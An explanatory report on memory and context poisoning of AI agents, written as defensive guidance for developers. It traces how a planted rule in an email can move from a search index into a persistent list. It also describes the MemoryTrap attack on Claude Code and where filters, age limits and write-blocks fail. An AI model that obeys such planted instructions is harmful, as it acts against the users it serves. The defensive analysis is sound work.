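OWASP (2025), a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software risks, published a Top 10 for agentic applications in December, with input from more than 100 experts. Memory and context poisoning is entry ASI06. The entry's co-lead argues in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) that stored context needs the same scrutiny as credentials.

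More concretely, Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* recommends validating data before the agent stores it, isolating memory between users and sessions, and limiting memory's size and age. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a summary by a company that sells such protection, also recommends recording where each entry came from, gradually removing unverified entries, and having a person review risky recalls. OWASP's reference program for ASI06 sits between the agent and its memory store and screens every read and write, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*.

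The attack research most clearly supports isolating each user's memory, because this removes MINJA's route to other users. Support for screening is weaker, since even the best of the four filters that Dash and colleagues tested missed more than half of the attacks that contained no explicit signs of an instruction.

An age limit helps only if it deletes the payload before the trigger occurs. If a user discusses tax once a year and the email arrives on a random day, a 90-day limit leaves about a 25% chance that the payload is still stored when she next does. The limit also deletes useful entries, such as her team's time zone. And it fails if the agent copies the payload into a new entry with a new date, so a copy should keep the expiry date of its source.

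Zep, the company behind the Graphiti memory system, gives the clearest provider advice. In *Memory security best practices*, it tells developers that "Memory is evidence for a decision" and never a permission to act. It also makes the application responsible for deciding what enters memory, how the model receives it and whether an action can run. This advice fits the evidence well, provided the developer enforces it in code, because the model may not follow a rule that is only written into the prompt.

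One mistake that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, considers common is setting access rules once and never revisiting them. Another is validating only what arrives through the public interface, which leaves tool outputs and the writes that consolidate memory unchecked. Unchecked consolidation writes are a particular problem for agents with more than one kind of memory.

### When an agent has several memories

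Piet and colleagues tested one backend at a time, but many products combine them. An attack can then enter through a memory that is easy to write to and reach the one that is easiest to read from. Suppose an assistant searches old conversations and also keeps a tool-written list. A stranger's email containing a malicious rule enters the search index automatically. Weeks later, a search returns the email, and the model saves the rule to the list. The rule then comes back in every session, whatever the topic.

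Even rare copying adds up. If a session returns the payload 10% of the time and the model copies it in 10% of those sessions, the chance of a copy within 100 independent sessions is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1 \times 0.1)^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

The rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for this combination.

Letta offers indirect evidence because it combines searches with a core memory that it always loads. When Yang and colleagues ran trajectories of up to 60 sessions, starting with an empty memory, the attack's reach into later tasks fell over time on the other four systems. On Letta it stayed at around 15%, even more than 30 sessions after the injection, and Letta still returned the payload over half the time. Yang and colleagues connect this to core memory. The attack failed when Letta's memory was already full of ordinary conversations, so what gets promoted to core memory seems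 to matter a great deal.

Coding agents have other places where text can persist. OWASP describes MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code discovered by Cisco researchers. A user cloned a repository, and the agent detected missing packages and offered to install them. After the user approved, the payload reached the agent's memory, its system prompt and its global hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. It persisted across sessions, projects and restarts. In version 2.1.50, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt. This closed the most trusted route, but users who had already been attacked presumably still had to clean the memory files and hooks. An installed package can also run its own code, so a defence that monitors only the memory tool might miss the write.

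A defence on one memory can therefore fail because of another. Storing only user messages in the RAG index does not stop the model from saving an email to its list. Another defence blocks writes after untrusted input, but in Piet and colleagues' version, only the tools that read or search the inbox trigger the block. If a payload is already in an unprotected index, a later session can retrieve it without opening the inbox, and the program will let the model copy it to the list.

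Taint labels handle this better, as long as one program tracks all the memories. Retrieving a labelled chunk marks the session, and everything written in a marked session gets the label, so a copy of the chunk saved to the list is labelled too. These rules don't depend on the type of store, so they should also work for combinations of memory types, though Piet and colleagues didn't test any. They would not cover a file that an installed package changes without going through the program.

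A developer whose product needs both search and a readable list could reasonably index only the user's messages and let the list change only when the user confirms the exact entry. Neither memory should store text that the other returns. If the agent can send messages or spend money, labels should cover both memories.
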